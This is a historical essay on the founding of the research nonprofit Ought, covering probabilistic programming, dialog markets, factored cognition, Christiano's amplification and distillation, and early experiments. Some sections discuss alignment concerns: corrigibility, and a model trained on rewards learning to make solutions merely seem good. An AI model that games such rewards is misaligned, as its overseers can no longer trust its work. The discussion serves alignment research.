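# The founding of Ought by Andreas Stuhlmüller, 2017 to 2018

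## Stuhlmüller's earlier research and his first plan for Ought

The cognitive scientist Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought, a San Francisco nonprofit that looked for ways to make machine learning support deliberation. Ought used "deliberation" to mean thinking a question through by weighing considerations, looking things up and reflecting. Machine learning works best when a clear result soon shows whether an answer was right. Stuhlmüller wanted it to help just as much with questions without such a result, like which career to choose or what to do about nuclear weapons.

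His first design, which he called a dialog market, would have paid people and programs to improve the notes behind a conversation. The design shows how he understood the problem. Ought soon moved away from it but kept some parts.

### Probabilistic programming

Stuhlmüller earned his PhD in MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, where he worked with Josh Tenenbaum, and then did postdoctoral research in Noah Goodman's Computation and Cognition Lab at Stanford. He and Goodman were already co-authors in 2010, five years before his thesis, and the lab lists him as a former graduate student as well as a former postdoc.

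In both places he mainly used probabilistic programming, which means writing a model of an uncertain situation as a program so that a computer can work out what follows from observed data. He and Goodman created WebPPL, a small probabilistic programming language embedded in JavaScript, and wrote an online book about how to build such languages.

Suppose that 1% of people have a disease, that a test catches 90% of the cases, and that the test also comes back positive for 5% of healthy people. Someone tests positive. How likely is it that they are ill? In WebPPL the whole situation takes a few lines:

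```
var model = function() {
  var ill = flip(0.01)
  var positive = flip(ill ? 0.9 : 0.05)
  condition(positive)
  return ill
}
Infer({method: 'enumerate'}, model)
```

The function `flip` tosses a weighted coin. In the model, a person has a 1% chance of being ill and gets a test result that depends on whether they are ill. `condition` discards every run in which the test is negative, and `Infer` works out how often the person is ill in the remaining runs. Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and 90 of them test positive. Of the 9,900 who are healthy, 495 test positive. So 90 of the 585 people who test positive are ill, or about 15%.

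In the language, the programmer only describes the situation, and a general inference engine does the calculation. The same engine handles this sum, which anyone could do on paper, and models far too complicated to work out by hand. Goodman and Stuhlmüller build several such engines in their book. One enumerates the possible runs and stores intermediate results to avoid computing them twice, while others sample runs at random.

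In his 2015 thesis, *Modeling Cognition with Probabilistic Programs*, Stuhlmüller used these programs to model minds. One program can contain another program's inference, so it can represent a person reasoning about what somebody else would conclude. He and Goodman had already applied the idea to language. A listener who hears that "some" of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who knew that all were red would have said so. The inference weakens if the listener knows that the speaker looked at only a few apples. Their model predicted that the speaker's knowledge would affect the listener's conclusions in this kind of way, and the results of two experiments with people fitted it well.

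The computation needed for inference in nested models grows quickly, and half of the thesis is about reducing it. One of its algorithms merges recurring subcomputations and reuses their results. Another does computation in advance to learn a fast function that maps observations directly to likely explanations. Ought would later want to do similar things with systems made partly of people, by reusing the answers to sub-questions and training a quick model on the output of a slow process. It is hard to know whether Stuhlmüller carried the ideas over deliberately, but he had certainly spent years on both.

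In 2016 Stuhlmüller, Goodman and the researcher Owain Evans also published a method for inferring people's preferences from their choices. It allowed for false beliefs and for choices that are inconsistent over time, whereas the simple approach assumes that people choose more or less optimally. In an accompanying experiment, human subjects who saw the same choices gave explanations similar to the method's, attributing the choices to systematic departures from optimal behaviour.

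On his personal site, Stuhlmüller says the question behind this work is "How can we better solve our problems?" He writes that machines are potentially much better than people at answering hard questions if someone can pose those questions formally. His example is the disease case without the numbers. Given a formal model of how diseases cause symptoms and a formal prior belief about how common the diseases are, a machine can reason precisely about what the symptoms imply. Nearly all of the difficulty is in posing the question formally. Someone with a stomach ache doesn't have a formal model of what causes it, and there may be no formal model for someone wondering about a career.

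### When Ought began

Stuhlmüller's technical report *Dialog Markets*, which his own publication list dates to 2016 without a month, took up questions of that kind. He observed that Google can name the capital of Turkey but cannot tell a person which career is right for them, because a good answer depends on facts about the person. A doctor who hears "Why do I have stomach pain?" asks when it started and where it hurts before suggesting a cause. Stuhlmüller proposed a market to produce conversations like the doctor's. The asker pledges a reward, people and machines contribute follow-up questions and replies, and the market divides the reward according to how much each contribution helped.

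Ought dates from about the same time, but it has no single founding date. Siviq's *Ought Inc*, a web copy of its US tax filings, gives 2016 as the year of formation and Delaware as the legal home, but no day of incorporation. Stuhlmüller's *Automating dialogs by learning cognitive actions on a shared workspace*, a post under Ought's name, appeared on 23 February 2017. The first tax return, also on Siviq, covers a period starting on 12 September 2017. Ought began that day with no assets and received its first gift. ProPublica's *Ought Inc*, from another database of filings, lists nothing earlier.

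Ought most likely existed on paper as a corporation from 2016, had a public name and plan by February 2017, and had money from September 2017. It had tax-exempt status by July 2018. Open Philanthropy, Ought's main early institutional funder, introduced it as a "new 501(c)(3) organization", the American legal category for charities. The best single founding year is probably 2017, when the work became public and the money came in.

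### The workspace

Many dialog systems of the time learned from transcripts to predict the next message in a conversation. This could work for tasks like booking a restaurant, but Stuhlmüller cared about what he called analytic dialogs, in which a good reply takes real thought. A human adviser might weigh evidence, look up a definition or do a calculation before replying. The transcript includes none of this work, so a program trained on it learns only from the finished replies. Such a program also has no principled way to tell that a reply is bad, and no natural place for a person to help with just part of a reply.

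His remedy was to put the thinking on the page. A lawyer or doctor with a new client takes notes, and over many clients works out better templates and checklists for those notes. In the same way, every conversation in Stuhlmüller's design has a workspace, an outline in ordinary language that holds what the user has said, the considerations so far, and things to discuss or investigate later. The program learns to predict the next edit to this outline instead of the next sentence of the conversation. It runs in a loop:

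1. Read the workspace, which starts out empty.
2. Choose an action: add a note, change, move or delete one, or wait.
3. After an edit, go back to step 1. After a choice to wait, do nothing until somebody else changes the workspace.

The program also talks to the user by editing the outline. If it adds a note to Alice asking for her name, she receives the note as a message, and her reply appears under it in the outline. She doesn't see most of the other edits. A program that only added messages to and from Alice would be an ordinary chatbot, so the older approach is a special case of this one.

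A program that has no good edit to make can post a question to the workspace and wait for a human helper or a specialised tool to answer it. For instance, to advise on a holiday, the system may need to know where the user lives. A small bot can look that up from the user's internet address, so no neural network has to learn how. Each human edit also gives the program a training example, which pairs a workspace with the action the person took next, so Stuhlmüller expected the machines to do a growing share of the work. He suspected that the arrangement would be useful even if people made every edit.

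Stuhlmüller acknowledged that, although transcripts existed in bulk, nobody had a collection of workspaces with the edits that produced them. He also expected the learning problem to remain very hard, even in small steps. The waiting rule had a more awkward gap because it relied on the program to recognise when a task was beyond its abilities. Stuhlmüller mostly set aside how a program could do that, treating it as a separate line of research.

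Stuhlmüller still preferred visible intermediate steps long after the market ended. In a 2023 Ought report, he and his colleagues split research tasks into explicit steps for language models to carry out. On one task, describing the placebo in a medical trial, accuracy was 65%, compared with 25% for a baseline that broke the task down less.

### Paying for edits

The market was supposed to supply the missing data. Stuhlmüller described three kinds of participants in *Dialog Markets*, an Ought overview that followed the technical report. People with questions would chat through a mobile app and could pledge money for more work on their conversations. Human helpers would browse open conversations on the web and earn rewards for useful edits, perhaps after signing a confidentiality agreement. Programmers would earn rewards by writing bots that reliably made useful edits. The rewards also gave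 Stuhlmüller a partial way to decide when a bot should wait, since a bot that predicted a negative reward for an edit would have an incentive not to make it.

In Ought's *Markets for microtasks with uncertain rewards*, Stuhlmüller used a Wikipedia page to illustrate the problem of deciding how much each contributor should get. Somebody sets aside $100 to improve the page over a month, and it receives about 500 edits. Some change a single character, some are major revisions, and some undo earlier edits. The average is 20 cents an edit, so judging any one edit carefully could easily cost more than the edit is worth.

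His baseline solution is to judge a random few and pay those generously. Check each contribution in depth with some probability ε. If the check finds that the contribution was worth r, pay r/ε. If no check takes place, pay nothing. The expected payment is

ε × (r/ε) + (1 − ε) × 0 = r,

which is what the contribution was worth, whatever the value of ε. Take a contribution worth $2 and set ε at 5%. The contributor gets $40 one time in twenty and nothing the other nineteen times, so $2 on average. If a careful check costs, say, $10, then checking everything would cost five times as much as the work is worth, while checking one contribution in twenty costs 50 cents per contribution.

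Under this rule, a helper's pay depends heavily on luck. The standard deviation of the payment is r√(1/ε − 1), or about $8.70 on that $2 contribution. A helper who makes twenty such contributions would earn $40 on average, but has a 36% chance of earning nothing. A smaller ε reduces the amount of checking but increases the variance. Stuhlmüller conceded that the variance could be "ridiculously high" and that real people dislike risk. He concluded that correct incentives are compatible in principle with limited supervision, so the practical task is to reduce the variance while adding as little bias as possible. He thought he had first encountered this view in conversation with Paul Christiano, the AI alignment researcher whose ideas would soon reshape Ought's plans.

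He proposed reducing the variance by predicting what contributions were worth. The system would evaluate a sample of contributions in depth, pay those contributors what their work turned out to be worth, and train a model on the results. Everyone else would receive the amount the model expected their contribution to be worth. He guessed that most of the model's predictive power would at first come from the contributor's record and other people's ratings. If a prediction was too uncertain to trust, the system could gather more information and pay people for ratings that reduced the uncertainty.

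This lets people game the system in ways that the random checks had mostly prevented. Under the lottery alone, a contributor's pay depends on a careful judge's evaluation of the work. Once pay depends on a model's predictions from surface features, people can supply the features without the work. Stuhlmüller's example is the discussion site Hacker News. If long comments tend to get the highest ratings, and a system therefore pays for length, it will soon attract long comments of low quality. He recognised this as Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. His replies are less convincing here than elsewhere. The system could reward people whose votes turn out to be predictive, which gives them some reason to keep voting honestly, and he expected machine learning to get better at handling shifting patterns.

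Some edits make sense only in context. A deletion, for example, may be vandalism or the first step of a good rewrite. To address this, he suggested showing the judge what came before and after, requiring contributors to bundle their edits into meaningful units or explain them, and valuing a whole group of edits before dividing the credit.

Even a judge with all the context may struggle to put a dollar figure on an edit, so Stuhlmüller proposed using the probabilistic methods from his earlier research. The payer would answer many easier questions, such as which contributions helped most, whether one helped more than another, and how much worse off they would have been without a particular contribution. He would then infer the right price using a probabilistic model that connects it to those answers. As in the disease test, the payer's answers are like the symptoms, and the value of the edit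 is like the hidden condition.

The market design still has a circularity, which Stuhlmüller had already called the grounding problem in the 2016 report. The market can treat "How much should the asker pay for this contribution?" as another question, with its own workspace and rewards. But it gives good answers only if its incentives are good, and its incentives are good only if it answers that question well. A sound judgement therefore has to come from outside the loop. The asker is the obvious source, but they came to the market because their original question was too hard to think through alone.

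### From helping people think to "scalable" deliberation

In the overview of the dialog market, Ought said its mission was to "leverage machine learning to help people think". By 2018 the mission was to "find scalable ways to leverage machine learning for deliberation". In its December update on the second half of that year, Ought wanted to work out how to "use machine learning to support tasks that require thinking and reflection". Stuhlmüller maintained in the same update that the mission had not changed, which seems fair as far as the general aim goes, though the word "scalable" did add something.

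Ought called an approach scalable if better machine learning or more computing power would make it more and more helpful without any further data from people. The dialog market of 2017 does poorly by that standard. Its programs learned by copying human edits, and its payments depended on human judgements of those edits, so improving it required more of both. Stuhlmüller had recognized that programs that pursued the reward directly, instead of imitating people, might in the long run do better than people, but the reward itself would still have depended on somebody's careful evaluation.

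On its "Our Approach" page, which Open Philanthropy dates to 2018, Ought still planned an app for the public and described itself as part research lab, part startup. In December Stuhlmüller wrote that the organisation had explained itself poorly and needed to be clearer about how much it was a lab and how much it was aiming at a product. Its research had meanwhile moved on from markets. Ought's *2018 07 16 progress update* (2018) opens with factored cognition, the question of whether people who each see only a small piece of a hard problem can solve it together.

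## Factored cognition and its debt to Paul Christiano's amplification

By the spring of 2018, factored cognition had replaced the dialog market as Ought's main project. Stuhlmüller gave a talk on it in April and May at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, at a joint seminar of DeepMind and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and at the institute. In July, Ought recommended the annotated slides as probably the best introduction to its work for people interested in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what the people they serve want.

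Ought's project page, *Factored Cognition*, explains the idea with a thought experiment. Suppose you have 15 minutes and a computer. You could answer many questions in that time, but not a question about a field of physics you have never heard of. Now suppose you can give up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has only 15 minutes, but the copies run so fast that you see their answers immediately. Together they add 25 hours of work. If every copy can call on 100 copies of its own, you have 10,100 assistants, who do about 2,525 hours of work. A third level would bring the total to roughly 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work.

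Each copy in the tree still has at most 15 minutes. Someone who studies physics for 2,525 hours can build on what she learned in the first week, but the copies know only what they write to one another. Ought wanted to find out what such a group could do, and whether some tasks would be impossible for a group of any size.

### One question per workspace

To get from imaginary copies to real people, Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks* makes three simplifying assumptions: everyone wants to help, everyone has the same background knowledge, and nobody is available for more than about 15 minutes. Assuming that everyone wants to help sets aside the dialog market's problem of how to pay people, though Ought still thought incentives were a big challenge. But even well-meaning people need a way to organise their work so that more hours keep producing better answers.

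Ought kept the workspace from its earlier plan but made it stricter. Each workspace has a single question at the top and one person working on it, who can write notes, send a reply or ask sub-questions. A sub-question opens a new workspace for a different person, who sees that question but not the context it came from. A budget limits the size of the tree of workspaces. Anyone who asks a sub-question decides how much of their own budget it may use and gets back what is left.

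Real assistants take time to answer. If the clock keeps running while someone waits for a reply, the whole tree has to finish within that person's 15 minutes, but stopping it lets them keep thinking during the wait. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* (March 2018) favors stopping the clock and giving the workspace to somebody new when the answer arrives. Several people may therefore use a single workspace in turn, and anything the first user didn't write down is lost.

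Some questions, such as why the hero of a novel crashed the car, concern material too long to type into a sub-question. Stuhlmüller handled these with pointers, short labels that stand in for a text or other data. Someone asked to summarize book #1 can open #1, which reveals a sentence or two and a pointer to the rest, or pass the label on unopened.

Pointers also save work. Someone who acts without opening a pointer would have done the same thing whatever was behind it, so software can store the action and reuse it. Ought's example is finding the length of a list. An empty list has length zero, and any other list is one item longer than the same list without its first item. Once the software has stored what people do in both cases, it has the outline of a procedure for finding the length of any list.

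Arithmetic is the easiest non-trivial case. Take 23 × 47, with a budget of six further workspaces:

```
What is 23 × 47?              1,081
    What is 20 × 47?            940
        What is 2 × 47?          94
    What is 3 × 47?             141
        What is 3 × 40?         120
        What is 3 × 7?           21
    What is 940 + 141?        1,081
```

The first person splits 23 into 20 and 3. They allow two workspaces for 20 × 47, three for 3 × 47 and one for adding the results. The person with 20 × 47 asks for 2 × 47 and puts a zero on the end. The person with 3 × 47 asks for 3 × 40 and 3 × 7 and adds the answers. Seven people take part, and only the first knows that the group is multiplying 23 by 47. One person with a pencil would be much quicker, but the same splitting would work on numbers too long for anyone to multiply in 15 minutes if pointers stood in for the digits.

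### Estimates, causes and choosing an approach

Sub-questions and pointers are together enough to carry out any algorithm. Stuhlmüller concluded that if a group fails at a problem, it must be because people working in short, separate tasks were unable to come up with the right program, since the system could have run it.

His other examples move gradually away from arithmetic. To estimate an unknown quantity, people can find upper and lower bounds for its components and combine them. He was also fairly optimistic about causal reasoning. In a later comment, Stuhlmüller sketched how a group might estimate the effect of X on Y. Someone looks for a Z through which the effect passes, others estimate X's effect on Z and Z's effect on Y, and somebody combines the two estimates. They would still need to check for the usual sources of error, such as an outside factor that influences both X and Y.

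Another example comes from probabilistic programming. People can update a belief on new evidence by listing every possible outcome with its probability, keeping the outcomes that fit the evidence, and rescaling their probabilities to add up to one. In the disease test from Stuhlmüller's earlier field, one person lists the four combinations of ill or healthy with positive or negative. Another removes the two with a negative test, which leaves "ill" at 0.9% and "healthy" at 4.95%. A third divides 0.9 by the total, 5.85, and gets about 15%, as the WebPPL program did. With 20 yes-or-no facts instead of two, the list would have more than a million entries. Stuhlmüller accepted this much work because he expected a fast trained model to eventually replace the computation.

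He also described the whole system much like a programming language. People choose actions, fixed rules turn each action into new workspaces, and the people and rules together form an evaluator, the part of a language that runs programs. He was probably bringing over habits from WebPPL and his thesis, though this is an inference.

The example he considered in some ways the most important was choosing how to decompose a problem. Suppose the question is how many dimes would fill a bathtub. The person at the top can first ask for a few different ways to approach it, get back a pointer to a list of five, and then ask for the result of applying each one. A larger budget for that first step might turn up a method that person would never have thought of. The group can also use some of its budget to work out how to look for methods. Without this delegation, the system would depend on each person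 happening to choose a good decomposition.

### Amplification and distillation

Ought described its taxonomy as mostly a review of Christiano's work, with a smaller contribution from dialog markets. Christiano had set out the central idea in *Capability amplification* (2016), where he was looking for a way to define what a powerful AI system should do. He wanted the system to act and judge better than people, so it couldn't simply imitate them or do what looked good to them. Stating precisely what people want would be enormously complicated. He therefore proposed defining a better system in terms of a weaker one.

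Suppose a weak question-answering system can't answer whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. It can state that solubility is measured by how much dissolves in a fixed quantity of water, and that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. A person who asks it for those facts can conclude that sugar is about six times as soluble, so together they can answer a question that the system couldn't answer alone. Christiano called this step amplification, and repeating it produces Ought's tree of workspaces.

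Repetition is expensive. If everyone in the tree has just two assistants, the tree doubles at each level, and after 20 levels it has 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2²⁰ = 2,097,151 nodes. Christiano's remedy was distillation, which means training one fast model to give the answers that the slow group would give:

1. A person answers questions with the help of two copies of the current model.
2. Train a new model to give the same answers without help.
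3. Put the new model in place of the old copies and go back to step 1.

Each question in a round now takes about three nodes, the person and the two copies. If distillation worked perfectly, the model after 20 rounds would give the same answers as the tree of two million nodes. In practice, every round needs many training questions, and mistakes in one round can carry over into the next. In the talk, Stuhlmüller described distillation as imitation because imitation is easier to explain. He later wrote that a competitive system would probably need reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards.

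Ought knew of no other concrete candidate for automating deliberation in a scalable way. Training a model on tasks paired with finished solutions would limit it to solutions as good as people can produce. Rewarding it for solutions that seem good would teach it to make them seem good, whether or not they are.

Ought worked on the amplification half. Distillation in rich domains would have needed much better machine learning than existed in May 2018, and Stuhlmüller said anything beyond basic automation was out of scope. He wanted to know whether small pieces of work could match what one person achieves by thinking for a long time, on essentially all important tasks. He also wanted to know whether, if so, a big enough tree of these pieces would outdo every other systematic way of solving problems.

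Christiano, who was then at OpenAI, worked on the training half. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described a method that "builds up a training signal for difficult problems by combining solutions to easier subproblems". Most useful tasks have no formula for scoring an answer. In this method, the standard for a good answer is implicit in how a person chooses sub-questions and combines the replies, and the model is supposed to learn that standard as it learns the task.

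They tried it on five toy problems. In one, the model sees a fixed way of shuffling 64 items and has to work out where an item ends up after many repetitions. Finding the position after 12 shuffles becomes two questions: where the item is after six, and where an item starting from there would be after six more. On all five, the model learned at worst modestly more slowly than one trained directly on correct answers, and used about twice as much computation per question. The direct method needed tens of millions of correct answers, while amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the procedure that did the decomposing. Stuhlmüller similarly argued that real tasks might not need an unreasonable amount of human data, because people who decompose problems are in effect writing algorithms, which software can run on large collections of data to produce more training questions.

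In these experiments, however, a short program did the decomposing, with no person involved. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the results "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks", which was the question Ought had taken on. They argued that humans probably could, partly because each round needs only a small improvement. If ten copies of a model do just 10% better together than one copy does alone, the next model has something to learn from. This is a fair argument for the early rounds, but it gives much less reason to expect the gains to continue, which Ought needed them to do.

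### Supervising the steps of reasoning

In his talk Stuhlmüller also presented factored cognition as a route to aligned AI. Researchers usually train a system by rewarding good results, but alignment depends on what the system is trying to do, which they can infer only indirectly from those results. He proposed supervising the reasoning as well. If a system reaches its conclusions through small steps that people endorse, any bad outcome has to come from a sequence of endorsed steps. Its designers also wouldn't have to settle hard questions about values or the theory of knowledge in advance, since the system would inherit people's uncertainty about them. Stuhlmüller called this "far from a guarantee" that the system would behave well, but a much better starting point.

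Distillation weakens the argument considerably. According to Christiano and colleagues, training discards the decomposition, and the model may solve a task in a completely different way. They considered this flexibility important because splitting a problem up is often much less efficient than treating it as a whole. But it also means that people have endorsed the steps behind the training answers, not the steps the model takes when somebody uses it.

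Stuhlmüller later realized that he had blurred this point. By the end of December 2018, according to Ought (2018), he had added a comment to the published talk about what he would change. He wrote that he had mixed up three ideas: training a model to take visible steps that an expert approves of, training it only on a large tree's questions and final answers, and looking inside the trained model to check that it faithfully does what the tree would do. A model can't copy an exponentially large tree step by step, so for the most ambitious uses the safety argument relies on that last check. The check would require tools for understanding neural networks, which were not part of Ought's project.

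Even if people endorse every step, the steps may add up to something nobody would endorse. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, raised this problem in his March 2018 critique, *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*. A crowd of well-meaning people could each do a fragment of the calculations for training a neural network without understanding the method or knowing whether somebody was using it for good or evil. Their good intentions therefore wouldn't guarantee that the system as a whole was well-meaning, and Yudkowsky couldn't tell what narrower assumption Christiano wanted to rely on. He also couldn't see a concrete version of the scheme in which everything worked at once.

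In 2018, Christiano ran a contest called *Prize for probable problems* for arguments against his amplification scheme. He gave the top award of $5,000 to Wei Dai for a post and discussion about the difficulty of learning corrigibility in small pieces. Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to let people correct it.

Ought had a partial answer to failures that nobody can see locally. Someone in the tree could ask for a pointer to the whole computation and have other people examine it, for instance to check whether it contained an enormous search. But Ought conceded that this inspection might be hard for the same reason as the original problem, since each inspector would see only a small part. The group could repair its own failures if it could already reason well about huge computations, but it might need those repairs first. The dialog market had run into a similar circular problem over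 payments.

In his comment Stuhlmüller also wrote that factored cognition is relevant to alignment but is not an approach to alignment on its own. Even if people can solve hard problems in small pieces, somebody still has to explain how to train an aligned system that way. This seems right, and it means that even the best result from Ought's experiments would have supported only one part of Christiano's scheme. Such a result would also have had uses outside alignment, such as tools for delegating mental work to other people. Stuhlmüller was still cautious years later, when he explained how Ought's research assistant Elicit related to alignment. He wrote that training powerful AI to break tasks down might be safer than training it on results alone, provided that the first method scales equally well.

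### Concepts that take months to learn

Stuhlmüller thought problems from halfway through a maths textbook looked particularly hard for factored cognition. Someone who attempts one has usually solved many easier problems first, and has picked up concepts and an intuition for what works. A group whose members have 15 minutes each would have to put those concepts and that intuition into writing.

Christiano had described an even harder version in 2016, in which people who have never encountered calculus, and who work for one day each, must together write a very good textbook on general relativity. A day may be too short for any of them to understand the theory, so the understanding would have to be spread over many people, none of whom understands the theory alone. They would still have to write individual sentences that explain it correctly.

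Stuhlmüller said it wasn't entirely clear to him how to do this. One way to start would be to translate the relevant parts of the maths book into detailed nested structures, so that people could ask whether one proposition implies another. He acknowledged that this resembled "good old-fashioned AI", the older tradition of writing out knowledge and rules by hand, and said Ought was essentially trying to succeed where that tradition had failed. He thought Ought's main advantage was that it could allow exponentially large computations, because nobody would ever run them directly. This addresses the computation needed to run the rules, but somebody still has to find the right ones. On the related problem of breaking down language understanding, he said that getting the decomposition right is substantially harder than doing the task.

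In his December comment, Stuhlmüller also admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in the talk's examples, because most of them split up a particular problem, such as an estimate, that people already know how to split. To go far beyond what the person at the top could do, the group would have to specify general algorithms for learning and for reasoning with concepts, which he expected to be harder to get right.

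Ought thought it reasonable to expect that full decomposition is impossible. If it were possible, people who never spend more than 15 minutes on anything could together do every task that now takes years of learning. Ought kept the goal anyway, because aiming for it might lead to systems that scale well in practice even if they eventually reach a limit. Stuhlmüller planned to look for that limit with problems chosen to strain the method, including textbook exercises, fact-checking a politician's statement, and puzzles that people tend to give up on and then solve in the shower the next morning.

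## What Ought's first experiments found

Ought's first large experiment was about distillation, the step in which a fast model learns to give a slow process's answers. Ought tested factored cognition with groups of people later, in the last months of 2018. The results did not settle whether people can solve hard problems in small pieces, but Ought learned a good deal about how difficult the question is to test.

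### Predicting slow judgments

Checking a politician's claim properly can take hours, so a large collection of carefully checked claims is very expensive. Ought and Owain Evans's group at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute wanted to know whether quick guesses could replace most of the slow work. A model would learn from many quick judgments and a few slow ones, then predict what a person would conclude after thinking. Ought's web page for the project, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, compares this to the first rounds of distillation, when amplification is still weak.

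The team built ThinkAgain, a website where volunteers gave the probability that a statement was true. Some statements required estimation. One example was that the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between a clock's hands at 1:45, is less than 15 million. Moscow has roughly 12 million people, so any angle above about 1.25 degrees makes the statement false, and the real angle is 142.5. Someone might reasonably say 50% at first and be certain a minute later. Volunteers had 15 seconds for a first answer, then 60 more to revise it, then another 180, and they couldn't look anything up. Other statements were political claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had already rated. For these the periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, and volunteers could search the web.

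In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning* (2018), Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues reported 18,577 judgments from 619 people on 2,379 estimation questions, and 7,974 judgments from 594 people on 1,769 political claims. About a third of the estimation judgments were slow. The median participant answered only five questions in each set.

They scored each method by its mean squared error, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the one the person gave, so lower scores were better. In some runs, they also hid 97% of the slow judgments to imitate a project that could collect very few.

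| Method | Political claims | Same, 97% hidden | Estimation | Same, 97% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.138 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.130 | 0.129 | 0.136 | 0.138 |
| Hierarchical linear regression | 0.123 | 0.127 | 0.098 | 0.114 |
| Average response, given the right answer | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.111 | 0.111 |

With all the data, the regression's error was about 29% lower than that of a constant 50% guess on estimation and 10% lower on politics. It pooled everyone's judgments on the same question and ignored the question's wording and the person answering, so it had no basis for predicting judgments on a question nobody had answered. The neural method could in principle learn about individual people and questions, but it barely beat the constant guess.

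Hiding nearly all the slow judgments did little harm to the algorithms' predictions on political claims, but this was a weak test because the slow judgments were closer to the quick ones than expected. Evans and colleagues also couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were all equally accurate, which left the algorithms few individual differences to learn. With fewer than 2,500 questions of each kind, a model had little chance of learning what makes a question hard.

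Two team members tried to predict the slow judgments by hand and did about as well as the simple models. Ought took this as some evidence that the dataset had no obvious patterns for better algorithms to find. A third task, in which researchers rated machine learning papers, attracted too few volunteers to be usable.

Stuhlmüller alone had put in about 400 hours, and Ought concluded that the project had taken a lot of labour for relatively little scientific gain. Evans and colleagues joked in their slides, *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments* (2018), that they had shown how to "spend a million dollars cleverly" without getting a conference paper. The million was part of the joke, not a budget figure.

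For its next academic collaboration, Ought planned to spend more time at the start on the project's purpose, and to decide every month whether to continue, change course or stop. It also put off further work on slow judgments until it could use data from factored cognition, since lessons from political claims might not carry over. Evans and colleagues had suggested that a future study could record the individual steps people take while thinking, which Ought's other software already did.

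### Mosaic: reading tests in 90-second pieces

Mosaic was a web app for building trees of questions and sub-questions. Until July 2018 Ought had tried it only informally, with one person doing the whole breakdown, and Ought admitted that it should have run basic tests with several people by then. A person who breaks down a question alone remembers the context at every step, so these trials gave little evidence about how people do when they see only a fragment. Ought first planned to have a human manager assign the work, but that proved too difficult. The group sessions began in earnest once Mosaic had an automatic scheduler.

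Ought then ran seven one-hour online sessions over about two months, each with 7 to 10 participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that works on AI alignment) and similar organisations. Participants answered reading questions from the SAT, the American college admissions test, in six of the sessions. They worked against the clock in every session but the last, usually with 90 seconds per workspace.

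Participants solved only a few of the questions they attempted. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours. At every level of the tree, participants had to read the question, work out what to ask, and write it clearly enough for a stranger. They also hadn't agreed on conventions, such as whether to return time they couldn't use well or spend it anyway.

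Ought became more optimistic about limiting text instead of time, for instance by allowing only 400 characters into and out of each workspace. Someone who can read only 400 characters of a long passage still depends on other people for the rest, but doesn't have to rush. This changed what the experiment tested, because the original thought experiment gave each copy 15 minutes, while a text limit let people think for longer if they saw only a little text.

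The other change was to add "oracles", participants with full background information and no budget limit. Oracles answer the sub-questions that everyone already expects people could answer by splitting them up, while the other participants work on those whose outcome is in doubt. This makes larger problems feasible, but the result then depends on the organisers being right about which parts are easy.

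Stuhlmüller was reluctant to draw conclusions, but wrote that if he had to say something, factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard". He was confident that the participants could learn to solve the SAT questions reliably with more practice and time, but thought the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem. This seems right, because one person can answer these questions in minutes, so even a perfect score would only have shown that people can still answer them when the work is split up. Ought wanted to know whether a group could solve problems that none of its members could solve alone.

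### Relay: programming puzzles in ten-minute turns

Mosaic was built on the assumption that people should work in a tree of separate questions. From September to November 2018, the contractor Ben Goldhaber built and ran Relay without that assumption, to see what people would come up with. Each player got ten minutes with a puzzle from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that usually need a program to solve. Players passed on their notes and code until somebody found the right answer, which the website could check.

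Ought counted 98 sign-ups and 281 attempts on 40 puzzles, which took about 47 hours in total. The players solved four puzzles. *Solving Math Problems by Relay*, a later account by Goldhaber and Evans, gives slightly different totals of 103 players and 48 hours, but the same four solutions.

Four out of 40 may understate how well splitting up work can do, because many of the chains probably stopped before even a lone solver would have finished. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The average puzzle got only seven turns, or 70 minutes, and fifteen got fewer than five turns, or 40 minutes at most.

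The players' skill varied a lot, which makes the result even harder to interpret. Some couldn't have solved these puzzles even with unlimited time. When a chain failed, the notes may have been inadequate, or the chain may not have included anyone able to solve the puzzle. To distinguish these explanations, Ought would have needed similar players to attempt the same puzzles alone with the same total time, but it didn't run that comparison. Goldhaber later said there wasn't much to conclude about the larger scientific question.

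In the longest chain, 41 players worked on a puzzle called Pandigital Step Numbers and made substantial progress, but their program still had a one-line bug when it reached the last player. To find it, a player had to understand both the puzzle and a fairly large program within ten minutes. I think splitting up the work was more to blame than the players, since an ordinary programmer who had written the whole program could have spent an afternoon looking for the bug.

 

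One player remembered spending a whole turn reading ten pages of notes. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a clear, self-contained next step. On one puzzle about prime numbers, that step was to write a fast test for whether a number is prime, which takes about ten minutes and doesn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle. So parts of these puzzles could be split off, but somebody first had to understand the whole puzzle well enough to find them.

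### Patchwork and Affable: automating the steps

Ought also built two command-line prototypes that could store and reuse people's actions. The first, Patchwork, was written in Python. Working on it persuaded Ought that it had perhaps built Mosaic too early, before it understood the underlying concepts. The engineer Derek Elkins wrote Patchwork's successor, Affable, in Haskell. Affable could export the stored actions as fairly readable Haskell code.

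Elkins tested it on the lambda calculus, a tiny programming language in which everything is a function. The expression λx.x, for instance, is a function that returns whatever it receives. He asked Affable what two expressions evaluate to, and worked through the sub-questions by hand:

```
(λx.x)(λy.y)               gives   λy.y
(λx.λy.x)(λw.w)(λz.z)      gives   λw.w
```

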